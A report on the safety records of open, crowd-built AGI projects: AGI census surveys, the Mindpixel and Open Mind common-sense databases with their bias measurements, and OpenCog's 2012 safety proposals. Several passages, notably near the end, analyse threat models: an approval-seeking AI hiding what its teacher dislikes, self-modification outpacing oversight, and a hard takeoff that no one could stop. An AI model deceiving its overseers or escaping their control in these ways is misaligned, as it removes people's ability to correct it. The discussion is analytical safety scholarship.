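# Safety record of open, crowd-built general intelligence projects

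## What counts as an open, crowd-built general intelligence project, and what a safety record can show

Open, crowd-built general intelligence projects are attempts to build broadly capable artificial intelligence in public, with much of the work done by people outside any one company or university. The first date from about 2000, when websites began collecting common-sense facts typed in by the public. Since then, programmers have shared code for building whole artificial minds, sponsors have offered prizes for machines that learn in general ways, and volunteers have trained language models and given them away. Some groups train models on computers that strangers lend them. The best-known recent projects are programs that let a language model act on a person's own computer.

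A project's safety record consists of what it promised, what it did, and any documented harm or near-harm. The record means little unless readers know what the system could do, because a project with no accidents may have had good rules or may have had software too weak to cause one.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can reason and act across a wide range of domains instead of in one specialised task. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, illustrate the difference with Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess and could do almost nothing else. They also note that a system can be general without being very sophisticated. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) treats human beings as the only existing case of general intelligence, and sets the bar for a machine at the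 versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects that bar, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way. Studying the projects doesn't require settling this disagreement, because they qualify by what they aim to build.

A project is open source if it publishes its code under a licence that lets anyone read, change and redistribute it. OpenCog, an AGI project led by the researcher Ben Goertzel, is an example. The label is harder to apply to AI models because the code is only one part of them. In its definition of open source AI, the Open Source Initiative also asks for the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces, and for the training data or enough detail about it. Many developers publish only the weights, so anyone can run or retrain the model without knowing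 exactly how it was made. Such models are usually called open weights, and one example is gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

In a crowd-built project, people outside any single employer supply a substantial part of the code, data, computing power, contest entries or add-ons. BigScience, a workshop in which more than 1,000 people from 250 organisations built the language model BLOOM, easily meets this definition. An openly released model is not necessarily crowd-built. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) notes that most open language models come from a "develop-then-release" process, with very little outside collaboration until the model is finished.

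Two kinds of software come up often. A cognitive architecture is a design for how memory, reasoning, learning and goals fit together in a whole mind. One example is Soar, which dates from 1981 and which John Laird leads at the University of Michigan. An agent framework is software that lets a language model plan and act with tools such as a browser, files or a command line. Users of one such framework, OpenClaw, run it on their own devices and connect it to WhatsApp, Slack and other channels. OpenClaw's own description lists uses such as checking inboxes, coordinating calendars and running coding agents. The builders of a cognitive architecture have to create the intelligence themselves, but a very small team can produce a very capable system with an agent framework because it can use a model that somebody else spent a lot of money training.

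### Which projects count

This report includes a project if it aims at general intelligence or a general-purpose agent, and if outsiders supply a substantial part of it.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) offers a workable test for what counts as a "general-purpose agent". Such an agent can do most of a task without continuous input from its user. It can break a high-level goal into steps, which in practice means using tools at least three times on its own. It has write access to a computer, so it can make changes there. It can also handle vague instructions and unfamiliar tasks.

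This half of the rule covers projects that do not call themselves AGI projects. OpenClaw, for example, presents itself as a personal assistant. Its creator, the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger, has argued that the best AI is specialised, according to Briefly's *OpenClaw creator makes a case for 'specialized intelligence' over superintelligence*. Yet he also told the news agency AFP that 2026 would be "the year of the general agent", as Claw Times (2026) reported. The two remarks do not really conflict. An assistant that will attempt any chore its owner sends it is general in the sense that matters for safety, even if its maker favours specialised AI.

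The other condition, outside contribution, excludes large laboratories such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Both aim at AGI and publish some code, but their own staff build the systems. A prize contest qualifies because outsiders submit the entries, and a project that trains a model on borrowed machines qualifies because outsiders supply the computing power. Whether outside contribution is "substantial" is sometimes debatable. OpenClaw, for example, began with one programmer and counts largely because anyone can publish add-ons for it.

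### The 2017 and 2020 surveys

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, seems to be the only organisation that has tried to count AGI projects systematically. Its first survey, *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017), found 45 projects, most of which published open-source code. Three years later, Fitzgerald and colleagues found 72 active projects in 37 countries. They found source code online for 33 projects and none for 34, and the other five offered code on request.

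Most of the rise from 45 to 72 projects came from better searching. The 2020 team added two sources, the company database Crunchbase and the code-sharing site GitHub, and took tips from readers of the first survey. Of the 39 projects new to the list, 24 had already been running in 2017. With this new information, the team revised the 2017 count to 70.

| | 2017, original list | 2017, recounted | 2020 |
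|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |
| Code online | 25 | 32 | 33 |
| Code on request | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| No code found | 17 | 35 | 34 |
| Safety: active | 13 | 16 | 18 |
| Safety: moderate | 4 | 11 | 12 |
| Safety: dismissive | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Safety: unspecified | 26 | 39 | 38 |

All three columns use the 2020 coding rules, so the 2020 figures should be compared with the recounted 2017 figures, which are almost the same. The share of projects with open code fell from over half on the original list to under half in 2020, mainly because the wider search added small private companies that did not share their code.

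The survey counted a project as open source if some of its AGI-related code was available for download. The 33 projects that met this criterion include OpenAI and NDEYSS, a GitHub project whose creator hopes eventually to copy human minds into machines. Not all 33 were crowd-built, and the survey did not measure how many were.

The team read each project's public statements and sorted the projects into four groups by their approach to safety. "Active" projects made dedicated efforts to address AGI safety issues, "moderate" projects acknowledged the issues without dedicated efforts, and "dismissive" projects argued that the concerns were incorrect or misguided. Projects were "unspecified" if the available sources had too little information to judge. For 2020, the team classed 18 projects as active, 12 as moderate, 4 as dismissive and 38 as unspecified.

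The survey's appendix gives the evidence behind each label, which is sometimes slight. OpenCog was labeled active because of a statement that an AGI should be able to behave more ethically than any human being, and that detailed work on OpenCog's goal system had not weakened this belief. SingularityNET, a marketplace for AI services under the same leader, was labeled unspecified. The company AGi3 was labeled moderate because its founder had mentioned "risks and dangers" in a 2015 interview. Monad was also labeled moderate, although its founder held that nobody need think about safety if they create AGI properly. Projects that both worked on safety and dismissed other people's worries were given the higher label. Susaro was therefore labeled active, because it promised an unprecedented degree of safety on its website, even though its founder had called a whole class of doomsday scenarios "extremely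 implausible". Omega, whose founder had called the risk "comical", was labeled dismissive.

So the 18 active projects are those that made a certain kind of public statement. Some did more (OpenAI and DeepMind were collaborating on safety research at the time), but the label does not distinguish them from the rest. A project could also be left out of the count because it took precautions but never mentioned them. Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledge this but still read the figures as strongly suggesting widespread neglect. That seems fair for the field as a whole, but it is too coarse a judgment to apply to any single project.

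The survey has other limits, most of which it acknowledges. It used only public sources, searched mainly in English, and collected most of its data between June and September 2020. It treats its count of 72 as a lower bound. It did not assess what any of the systems could do, but used project size as a rough proxy and warned that this might mislead.

In hindsight, the survey's largest gap comes from its decision to leave out projects that worked only on deep learning, the neural-network technique behind today's language models, unless they explicitly said they were trying to build AGI. There were too many such projects to examine one by one, and they would have swamped the results. But the volunteer model groups and agent frameworks of the following years grew out of this technique. The survey gives good coverage of an older kind of AGI project, often small and often built around one researcher's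 theory of the mind.

No later census of AGI projects appears to exist, and the closest substitutes are two surveys of AI agents. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) found that 16 of 18 academic systems had released their code, and that there was little public information about safety testing. For the second edition, Staufer and colleagues examined 30 widely used agents in more depth. The seven with an open-source framework all came from companies. The team looked for eight items of information on each agent's safety, evaluation and social impact, and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. The second edition closed at the end of 2025, shortly before OpenClaw became famous. It covers only successful products, so it leaves out crowd-built projects that had not become one.

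### Three questions, and how to read the answers

Public statements are a poor guide to conduct, so for every case this report covers who coordinates the work, what, if anything, people check before accepting a contribution, and what happened.

Coordination matters because someone must have the authority to refuse a contribution or withdraw a bad release. A foundation, a company, a prize-giver or a single programmer may hold that authority, and who holds it can change quickly. In February 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that Steinberger was joining the company and that OpenClaw would continue in a foundation with OpenAI's support (Fortune, 2026).

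Vetting means checking contributors and their contributions, and removing bad material afterwards. The checks needed depend on what the crowd supplies, so a team that reviews every line of code can still accept bad data. Bad contributions can include false facts, datasets containing illegal material, contest entries that game the test, and add-ons that steal passwords.

"What happened" covers documented harm and near-harm. Often nobody has documented any, which raises the question of how much credit the project deserves. For example, AIXI, one of the 72 projects in the 2020 survey, is at its core a proof about what an ideal program would do with infinite computing power. Approximate versions exist in code, but the ideal machine cannot hurt anyone because it cannot run, not because of any precaution its inventor took.

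The general point is a piece of elementary probability. A clean record is evidence of good practice only to the extent that a careful project is more likely to have one than a careless project:

P(clean record | careful) ÷ P(clean record | careless)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a powerful system has a 60% chance of a visible accident if the project is careless and a 10% chance if it is careful. A clean record is then 0.9 ÷ 0.4, or 2.25, times as likely from a careful project as from a careless one. Someone who started at 50% confidence that the project was careful should move to about 69% after seeing a clean record. Now suppose the system can do very little, and the chances of an accident are 1% and 0.2%. The ratio is 0.998 ÷ 0.99, barely above 1, and the same person should move from 50% to only about 50.2%. The weaker system is more likely to have a clean record, but that record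 is almost no evidence of care. For the same reason, clean records from projects that could do little harm cannot settle the old argument over whether open development makes AGI safer.

OpenClaw is at the other end of the scale. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*, Fridman, who admires the project, calls a powerful agent with system-level access a "security minefield". A year without trouble from software like that would be informative. For a weak system, most of what one can learn comes from the first two questions, because a project's rules for accepting contributions can be inspected whether or not anything went wrong.

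Bad records also need to be corrected for how hard people looked, because the number of reported flaws depends on both that and how many flaws exist. If one program has 100 flaws and outsiders find 5% of them, it will have 5 reported flaws. If another has 20 and a crowd of researchers finds 60% of them, it will have 12, more than twice as many as the first program, despite having a fifth as many flaws.

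The figures in the agent index fit this worry, though 30 agents are too few to prove much. Staufer and colleagues found information on all eight safety entries for only one agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, which is also one of the eight agents with known incidents or reported security concerns. The agents from Moonshot AI and Manus tied for the least information, with one entry each, but only Manus's is among those eight. The index doesn't show whether Moonshot's agent is safer than Claude Code or whether fewer people have tried to break it.

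Reported flaws can still be real, and an actual theft or leaked file is much harder to dismiss than a weakness that a researcher demonstrated in a laboratory. But the raw totals deserve suspicion, especially totals of security advisories, which are formal reports of suspected weaknesses that a project's maintainers either confirm and publish or close as invalid. For a program as popular as OpenClaw, those totals reflect the size of its audience as well as the quality of its code.

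## Mindpixel and Open Mind Common Sense: facts typed in by the public

In 2000, two projects began asking the public to type in facts that everybody knows but hardly anybody writes down, such as that people with colds sneeze. Chris McKinstry, who operated telescopes at an observatory in Chile, launched Mindpixel in July. Push Singh, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), announced Open Mind Common Sense two months later. Both men thought a machine would need such common sense to be generally intelligent. Since 1984, a project called Cyc had been paying trained staff to enter such facts in a special programming language. In *Re GAC*, McKinstry (2001) put the price of one core Cyc rule at about $50. Volunteers on the web would do the work for free or, in Mindpixel's case, for shares in the company.

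Both founders had ambitious goals. McKinstry said in *Chris McKinstry Replies*, an interview on the website Slashdot, that he wanted to extract the entire content of an average person's mind, one yes-or-no answer at a time. According to *Like Minds*, Kushner's (2008) magazine history of the two projects, Singh referred in his announcement to "a computer with the basic intelligence of a person".

Mindpixel eventually received about 1.5 million statements from nearly 50,000 people. McKinstry had estimated that a working digital brain would need roughly a billion. *The Public Acquisition of Commonsense Knowledge* (Singh, 2002) reported that Open Mind had about 400,000 items from about 8,000 people. By 2005, Singh put the totals at 750,000 items and 15,000 people.

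### How Mindpixel checked a statement

Mindpixel accepted only statements that people could judge true or false. Before submitting one, a contributor had to judge 20 statements from other users. At least 20 other people then voted on the new statement without knowing who had written it. The database, which McKinstry called GAC, for Generic Artificial Consciousness, recorded the share who voted "true". Because contributors cast 20 votes before each submission, the crowd in principle produced just enough votes to check its own entries.

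The project also graded its users. Those who kept voting against the majority lost status and eventually their place in the project. Users also lost status if they submitted statements that others could not agree were true or false.

*Action Dynamics Reveal Parallel Competition in Decision Making*, a 2008 psychology experiment by McKinstry, Dale and Spivey, used some real Mindpixel entries. One was "Is the sky ever green?", with a truth value of .3. If 20 people had voted on it, 6 would have said yes, and the database would have kept the entry with that score. "Should you brush your teeth everyday?" scored 1.0 and "Is a thousand more than a billion?" scored 0. Both are good entries by Mindpixel's standards, because voters agreed completely on each and a machine must also be taught what is false. Voters were split on "Is murder sometimes justifiable?", which scored .6.

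Twenty votes measure public opinion on such a question only roughly. A score of .6 has a 95% margin of error of about 21 percentage points either way, so the public might be evenly split on the murder question, or four-fifths of it might say yes.

Many statements probably never got their 20 votes. McKinstry (2001), in *GAC*, reported over 8 million answers and more than 50,000 statements that had reached the threshold. Those statements needed only about a million votes, so the rest must have gone to further checks on them or to statements still short of 20. In 2005 McKinstry released a set of 80,000 statements for research, about 5% of what the public had sent in.

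McKinstry promised contributors 20 shares for each submission, and people who contributed more were supposed to get more say in running the project. Kushner found no commercial partners behind the shares and concluded that McKinstry apparently never intended to honour his promises. Mindpixel lost its free server in September 2005, McKinstry died in January 2006, and nobody seems to have the full database.

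### How Open Mind checked a statement

Open Mind had much more control over the form of entries than over whether they were true. Singh wanted people with no training to contribute in plain English, and built about 25 activities for them. In one, the site showed a two-sentence story (Bob had a cold and went to the doctor) and asked for background facts. Others used templates, sentences with a blank to fill in.

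A volunteer completes the template "A hammer is for ____" with "hitting nails", and the site stores the whole sentence. Software then matches the sentence against a list of patterns and files it as a statement about function. In ConceptNet, a network of concepts that the MIT team built automatically from these sentences, it can become the link "hammer, UsedFor, hitting nails". The template keeps the grammar simple enough for software to read, but a volunteer can put anything in the blank. ConceptNet also came to contain the link "church, UsedFor, brain washing", which may have entered this way.

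McKinstry immediately saw the weakness in Open Mind and asked Singh in an online argument, "How do you keep garbage out without any form of validation mechanism?" He also typed statements into Open Mind, including "Jesus was a superstar" and "McKinstry is competing with Push". Open Mind later scored its statements, and a programmer used those scores to convert ConceptNet entries into Mindpixel's format.

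Singh complained that McKinstry ran Mindpixel as a company, with worthless shares, instead of making the data public immediately. Open Mind let anyone download its data. Mindpixel depended on McKinstry and stopped when he died. Singh died a few weeks later, and his colleagues at MIT continued Open Mind.

### What a majority vote can catch

Voting works well against nonsense and casual vandalism. Suppose that one voter in ten is a vandal who calls every absurd statement true, and that everyone else answers honestly. The chance that vandals will outnumber honest voters in a random group of 20 is less than one in a million. (A vandal with hundreds of accounts would do better.)

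Voting doesn't correct a mistake that most voters share. If 70% of contributors believe that lawyers are dishonest, the statement will win a majority of 20 votes about 95% of the time, and a majority of 200 votes almost always. More votes protect the database from a few bad contributors, but they also make a common prejudice look more certain.

Mindpixel's rule against habitual dissenters probably made this only slightly worse, because a person who rejected a popular prejudice would still agree with everyone else about teeth and billions, and so would rarely seem like a habitual dissenter. The larger danger came when somebody used the data. The database kept the .6 on the murder question, which at least recorded the disagreement. But a later conversion tool, written for an older AI language that could not store such shares, kept every statement at .5 or above and dropped the number.

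McKinstry would not have accepted that a shared prejudice was an error. He was trying to model the average person, and wrote that "any contradictions in GAC are real contradictions in us". Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, replied within the hour. In *Re: GAC*, Yudkowsky (2001) pointed out that it would be easy to find 20 people to confirm that Christianity is the one true religion, and 20 more for Judaism, Hinduism or Zoroastrianism, though hardly anyone believes all four. So a collection of majority opinions need not resemble any one person's mind. It also goes out of date, since a 2002 vote on who is president of the United States would be wrong by 2009.

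McKinstry wanted GAC to "babysit" an evolving artificial consciousness, rewarding and punishing it at machine speed according to how human its answers were. If the plan had worked, the quality of the votes would have mattered a great deal, because the system would have been rewarded for repeating popular prejudices. McKinstry does not seem to have seen this as a safety problem, and the threat to civilisation he discussed on Slashdot was an asteroid.

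GAC never came close to that role. McKinstry called it "just a database", and Yudkowsky compared it to a frozen picture and said it could not count as AI until it could predict answers it had not already collected. We can therefore learn almost nothing about Mindpixel's voting rules from its lack of accidents. But by 2008 the Honda Research Institute in California was using Open Mind's data to give robots some common sense. There seem to be no reports of a robot doing harm because of it. The documented problem with ConceptNet is prejudice.

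### Measuring prejudice in ConceptNet

Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Lawyers are Dishonest?*, measured how often favourable or unfavourable generalisations about groups of people appeared in two collections of common-sense knowledge, ConceptNet and GenericsKB. GenericsKB is unrelated to Open Mind and consists of sentences that software gathered from public websites.

The team drew up a list of 329 words for nationalities and origins, genders, religions and professions, and pulled out the statements that mentioned them. They turned ConceptNet's links into sentences and hid the group's name, so that the measuring software could not react to the name itself. Then they ran two programs on every sentence. One rated sentiment, meaning how positive or negative the wording was, and the other rated "regard", meaning how well or badly the sentence portrayed the group. For each group, the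 score was simple:

share of negative statements = negative statements about the group ÷ all statements about the group × 100

They calculated the share of positive statements in the same way, because "British people are brilliant" is also an unfair generalisation. The overall figures below combine positive and negative statements.

| | ConceptNet | GenericsKB |
|---|---|---|
| Statements tested | over 100,000 | about 30,000 |
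| Positive or negative, by sentiment | 4.5% | 36.5% |
| Positive or negative, by regard | 3.4% | 38.6% |
| Sentiment program agreed with people | 83.1% | 70.3% |
| Regard program agreed with people | 75.4% | 60.9% |

Some groups fared worse than ConceptNet's average. About 17% of the statements about the worst-affected group were negative by the regard measure. ConceptNet also had thousands of statements about some groups and none about others.

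The percentages are rougher than they look. Mehrabi and colleagues paid crowdworkers to label 3,000 ConceptNet statements as prejudiced, favourable or neutral, and compared their answers with the programs'. When the regard program flagged a statement as prejudiced, the workers agreed only 34% of the time, though it found 70% of the statements they considered prejudiced. The sentiment program was right 53% of the time but found only 26%. These figures imply that, in the labelled sample, the regard program counted about twice as many prejudiced statements as the workers did, and the sentiment program about half as many. The workers also did not agree especially well among themselves.

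Even so, the difference between the two collections is probably real, since ConceptNet's rate is about a tenth of GenericsKB's on both measures. Open Mind's volunteers and templates should not get all the credit, because ConceptNet also includes material from experts, such as the dictionary-like database WordNet, and many of its links are bare definitions with little room for opinion. The study did not measure the volunteers' sentences separately, so the true rate among them could be well above 4.5%.

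Prejudices in the data also appeared in software that used it. The team tested COMeT, an early language model that other researchers had trained further on ConceptNet to generate new common-sense facts. It produced statements such as "muslim, Causes, terrorism", and on average about 25% of its statements about religious groups were negative by the regard measure. ConceptNet may not be the only source of these prejudices, because the underlying model had already learned from a lot of other text.

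Removing the offending statements helped a little. The team deleted every ConceptNet statement that either program had rated positive or negative and retrained COMeT on the rest. People judged 60.5% of the retrained model's output to be neutral, up from 55.8%, but the share they considered valid fell from 55.8% to 49.9%. Such a broad filter removes true and harmless statements along with the prejudiced ones. Volunteers who later assembled training sets for language models faced the same trade-off with much larger collections and worse material.

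### The word vectors, and ConceptNet today

ConceptNet's developers had already tried to reduce stereotypes in Numberbatch, the project's set of word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers that stands for a word, and words that people use in similar ways get similar lists. Vectors learned from ordinary text pick up stereotypes too. If the text mostly mentions nurses alongside women, the numbers for "nurse" move closer to those for "woman". Numberbatch combines vectors learned from text with the links in ConceptNet.

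In 2017 Robyn Speer, who led this work, released version 17.04, which included a correction for stereotypes. *ConceptNet Numberbatch*, by Speer, Chin and colleagues, describes the corrected vectors as less prejudiced than word2vec and GloVe, two popular alternatives. The developers had an interest in this result, but Mehrabi and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Sweeney and Najafian that also found ConceptNet's vectors less biased than others.

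The same release also contained a more ordinary mistake, in which the English-only download matched vectors to the wrong words. The developers admitted in ConceptNet's *Bugfix* that they had tested the vectors but had not tried loading every exported file back in. Version 5.5.5 of ConceptNet included a command that checks any set of word vectors for gender and ethnic bias, so outsiders could test the developers' work as well as their own.

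Correcting the vectors did not correct the statements, and Mehrabi and colleagues found their examples in ConceptNet 5.7, a later version. In 2021 they described ConceptNet as the most widely used network of its kind for common-sense reasoning, although Open Mind itself had stopped in 2016. Language models now learn most everyday facts from ordinary text, so there is much less reason to ask the public to type them in. The newest word vectors from ConceptNet appear to be version 19.08, released in 2019.

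## OpenCog and SingularityNET: an open cognitive architecture with a written safety plan

OpenCog's developers wanted to build a mind themselves, whereas Mindpixel and Open Mind gathered facts for one that others would have to build. Their leader, Ben Goertzel, has worked on AGI since the 1990s, and much of OpenCog's code came from his company, Novamente. In 2012 Goertzel and a colleague, Joel Pitt, published a list of nine ways to make such a project safer. Few open AGI projects have a written safety plan this detailed, so OpenCog offers an unusual chance to compare a plan with what the developers went on to build.

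### How OpenCog works

OpenCog's programs share one store of knowledge, called the Atomspace. It is a graph, a set of points joined by links. For example, a link between a point for Socrates and a point for being human records that Socrates is human. Links can also join other links, so the graph can hold a statement about a statement, such as that Plato believed Socrates was wise.

Several programs read this graph and add to it. Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) draws uncertain conclusions from its contents. MOSES evolves small programs by trying many variations and keeping the ones that do well. ECAN allocates computing time to different parts of the graph. Goertzel expects these programs to help one another, which he calls cognitive synergy. For example, if a robot cannot reason out how to open a door, it might try many movements, find one that works, and store it where the reasoning program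 can use it.

*OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) traces the design to Webmind, a late-1990s attempt to spread an AI across the internet. Its successor, the Novamente Cognition Engine, already had an Atomspace. Large parts of that system became open source in 2008 under the name OpenCog, and programmers outside the company then began to extend it. By about 2020 the developers had found OpenCog hard to use, hard to run at large scale, and considerably slower than the software other researchers used for neural networks. They decided to rebuild almost everything and called the new system Hyperon.

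Hyperon's main novelty is a programming language called MeTTa. If the Atomspace holds the rule that every human is mortal, a MeTTa program can query what follows from Socrates being human, and the software applies the rule and returns that Socrates is mortal. The program is itself part of the Atomspace, so other programs can read or rewrite it. People can therefore check which rule led to an answer, which is very hard to do with a neural network. But the system can also change its own rules, so someone who inspected it might not understand it a few days later.

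### Who wrote the code and who chose the direction

As with other open-source software, outsiders could send changes to OpenCog, and the developers who controlled the main copy decided whether to accept them. Some contributions were large, such as Linas Vepstas's component for searching the Atomspace for patterns, which eventually became almost a programming language of its own.

A smaller group set the direction. In a 2010 essay that the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) published, Goertzel wrote that by then he did very little programming and worked on theory, design, management and fundraising. The core Hyperon team chose to create MeTTa after what the developer Alexey Potapov calls a long consideration of alternatives. Goertzel and colleagues warn against treating Hyperon as one person's product. Still, an outsider who disagreed with Goertzel about safety could probably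 do little except argue or start a separate project from a copy of the code.

The safety plan, *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012), quotes the programmers' saying "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow" and argues that public code gets more criticism than secret code. But none of its nine proposals is a rule for vetting contributors or contributions. Ordinary code review catches what reviewers recognise as mistakes, such as a crash or a wrong answer. A change that made OpenCog much better at planning would have looked like an improvement, and reviewers would have needed some other rule to make them ask whether it was also dangerous.

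Developers could raise such worries on OpenCog's public mailing list, but a warning there didn't oblige anyone to act. In one post to the list, Linas Vepstas described the systems behind Facebook and YouTube as a kind of proto-AGI and called AGI "a kind of nuclear bomb for the brain". He asked readers whether they really wanted to go down this path.

### The case for open development

Goertzel and Pitt compare two ways of building an AGI. In a closed project, a group chosen for brilliance and good character works in secret. In an open project, anybody can see the code and join in, as with Linux. They think the open way is probably better, but they call this an intuition and do not try to prove it.

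Much of Goertzel and Pitt's case is about how closed groups can fail. Outsiders may take the work by force, a member may defect with it, or someone may subvert the leaders. The two are also sceptical of any self-appointed elite deciding what is best for everyone. These are good reasons to doubt that secrecy will last forever, but weaker reasons to publish, because secrecy that lasts only five years still keeps the technology from most people for that time.

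Goertzel and Pitt admit the main danger of openness, that terrorists could copy the code, develop their own version and create something "terribly dangerous and destructive". They answer that information about many dangerous technologies is already public, yet terrorist groups make little use of it, apparently because people who can turn published science into working machines seldom join them. They add that nobody can measure how much protection this gives.

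That answer was more convincing for a research program in 2012 than it would be for a finished AGI. A group without engineers cannot do much with a chemistry textbook, but an AGI that could do engineering would supply the missing skill. Also, if OpenCog's developers had discovered that a release was dangerous, they could have taken it off their own website, but they could not have deleted the copies and forks that other people already had.

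The philosopher Nick Bostrom favoured nearly the opposite policy. According to Goertzel (2015), he wanted heavy regulation of advanced AI, and perhaps a rule that only a small set of government-approved researchers could work on it. Goertzel and Pitt had already argued that governments would never manage this, because officials could not tell AGI research from useful everyday software until some breakthrough made human-level AI look close, which they called an "AGI Sputnik" moment. After that, they argued, the benefits would be so obvious that some countries would race ahead whatever the others did.

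They may be right about a worldwide ban, but developers can keep dangerous code private without one. The difficulty of regulating AGI is therefore not in itself a reason to publish the code.

### What became of the nine proposals

Yudkowsky's term "Friendly" AI means AI that acts with human benefit in mind. Goertzel and Pitt do not think anyone can guarantee it. They hope to make it more likely, but say nobody can estimate by how much.

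The paper's first proposal is to design an AGI that can hold every kind of ethical knowledge people have. It links ethics to six kinds of memory. A child who wants another child's toy may remember an earlier scolding, know a rule against stealing, feel the other child's distress, or simply have a habit of asking first. OpenCog had some form of each memory, and the paper explains how each could store ethical lessons. For example, the system would begin with a bias towards seeking its teacher's approval. These ethical uses were only a design, and the paper reports no test of them. It also does not discuss whether a system seeking approval might learn to hide what its teacher would dislike.

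The second proposal is to teach ethics in stages, with practical lessons about sharing before abstract ones about justice. Goertzel and Pitt intended human players to teach OpenCog in a video game where it controlled some of the characters. In 2026 Goertzel still described this kind of education as a plan, but he now hoped Hyperon would learn how to benefit people by working in schools and healthcare.

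The third proposal, a stable system of goals, got furthest. The designers choose a few top goals, and the AGI works out smaller goals that serve them. OpenCog's game characters already had a motivation system, which the team took from the psychologist Dietrich Dörner. Each character had demands for energy, certainty (which made it explore) and the company of others. The team ran experiments to see how these demands affected one another, so this proposal was built and tested in a simple form. But Goertzel and Pitt say that they did not choose the goals to promote Friendliness, and the experiments could not show whether a character would treat people well.

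The fourth proposal is to keep self-improvement slow at first and to involve people in it. The AGI should have a built-in desire to consult humans before it changes itself. This was hypothetical in 2012, because OpenCog could not improve itself in any worrying way, but it is less so now. Goertzel reports in the 2026 essay *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* that his team's OmegaClaw agents, which combine a language model with Hyperon's memory and reasoning, show a "remarkable ability" to revise their own code and architecture. They do this partly through conversation with people, as the 2012 paper recommended, but Goertzel mentions no speed limit and nobody who must approve a change.

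The fifth proposal is to connect the AGI closely to the "Global Brain", meaning humanity and its computers treated as one information system. Thousands of people could then teach the AGI at once, and websites could collect the public's values for use as its top goals. AI agents that search the web are now common, but the plan to collect values was never carried out. That plan resembles McKinstry's for Mindpixel, and Yudkowsky's objection that majority opinions need not form one person's mind applies here too.

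The sixth proposal is partly an answer to that problem. Goertzel and Pitt want people who disagree deeply to talk until they reach a new position that each side agrees keeps enough of its own view, rather than an average of everyone's opinions. They model this on a method used by negotiators in South Africa near the end of apartheid, in which opponents explored possible futures together in great detail. Yudkowsky had suggested that software should work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Goertzel and Pitt would rather have people do this work themselves, which seems wise, but they had no software for doing it on a global scale and called building it a significant challenge.

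Their seventh proposal is to create a community of AGIs with similar ethics that can correct any member that goes wrong. To do that, the AGIs would have to understand one another's thoughts. OpenCog's design included a translation system for this, called Psynese, but nobody had built it, and OpenCog still ran mostly as a single application. Goertzel and Pitt concede that a community offers no protection if one member suddenly becomes far more intelligent than the rest. Goertzel also seems to have doubted that the future would contain many separate AGIs competing for resources. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute, agreed with him in an exchange two months later (Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2*), but did not think this made AGI any less likely to develop dangerous drives.

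The eighth proposal is that ethical theory should keep pace with the software. The only mechanism the paper describes in any detail is an "AGI Nanny", a machine at least as intelligent as a human, with the power to watch and police the world until people understand AGI well enough to continue developing it. Goertzel and Pitt ask how such a machine could come to power ethically but do not answer. They imagine a careful team building the Nanny while a hurried team races to build an unrestrained AGI, each from its own fork of the same code. In that case, publishing OpenCog would have helped the hurried team as much as the careful one.

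The last proposal, to develop advanced AGI "sooner not later", is the only one the project plainly carried out. The same ideas lead to slower progress on weaker computers, so an early start should leave more time to think about ethics. In a LessWrong thread about *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, one reader pointed out that this advice suited Goertzel's own interests. Another thought the whole approach would fail if AGI improved very suddenly, or if the world already had far more computing power than the first AGI needed. The advice could still be right, since starting early is one way to avoid such a surplus of computing power. But it helps only if the early work is on the kind of AI that ends up mattering. Deep learning advanced without OpenCog, so OpenCog's early start gave people little extra time to prepare for language models.

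OpenCog's roadmap once projected human-level AGI between 2019 and 2021, and included a promise to consult the Singularity Institute about safety along the way. The developers never came close to human-level AGI. The survey was fair in one sense to label OpenCog "active" on safety, because Goertzel had thought about the subject for years, but most of the nine proposals were precautions for a machine that did not exist.

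### The Singularity Institute and the "Scary Idea"

OpenCog's first backers included some of the people most worried about AGI. In 2008 the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, and Novamente paid to start the project. Goertzel became the institute's Director of Research, although he says OpenCog was the only research he directed there. The relationship weakened after Michael Vassar took over the institute from Tyler Emerson, and by 2012 Goertzel and Pitt had reported that the institute preferred closed development.

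Goertzel explained the disagreement in October 2010, in the essay IEET published, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. Readers had filled his blog's comments with messages saying, in effect, that they hoped OpenCog would fail so that it wouldn't kill everybody. The "Scary Idea" was that anyone who builds an advanced AGI without a proof of its safety will very probably end the human race.

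Goertzel had not found a clear argument for this in the institute's writings, so he assembled one. Most possible minds would not care about people. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values might soon lose all respect for actual human values. At some level of intelligence, the AGI would probably begin a "hard takeoff", improving itself too fast for anyone to stop it. Unless its makers had proved it Friendly beforehand, it would become superhuman and have no interest in keeping people alive.

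He found the claim about possible minds fairly plausible and doubted the others. He thought human values were robust, because they had already changed many times. He accepted that a hard takeoff was possible, but only after an AGI had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent person, and he expected AGI to reach that level gradually. He also doubted that anyone could prove a practical AGI safe. GOLEM, his own design for a provably safe system, needed far too much computing power to build.

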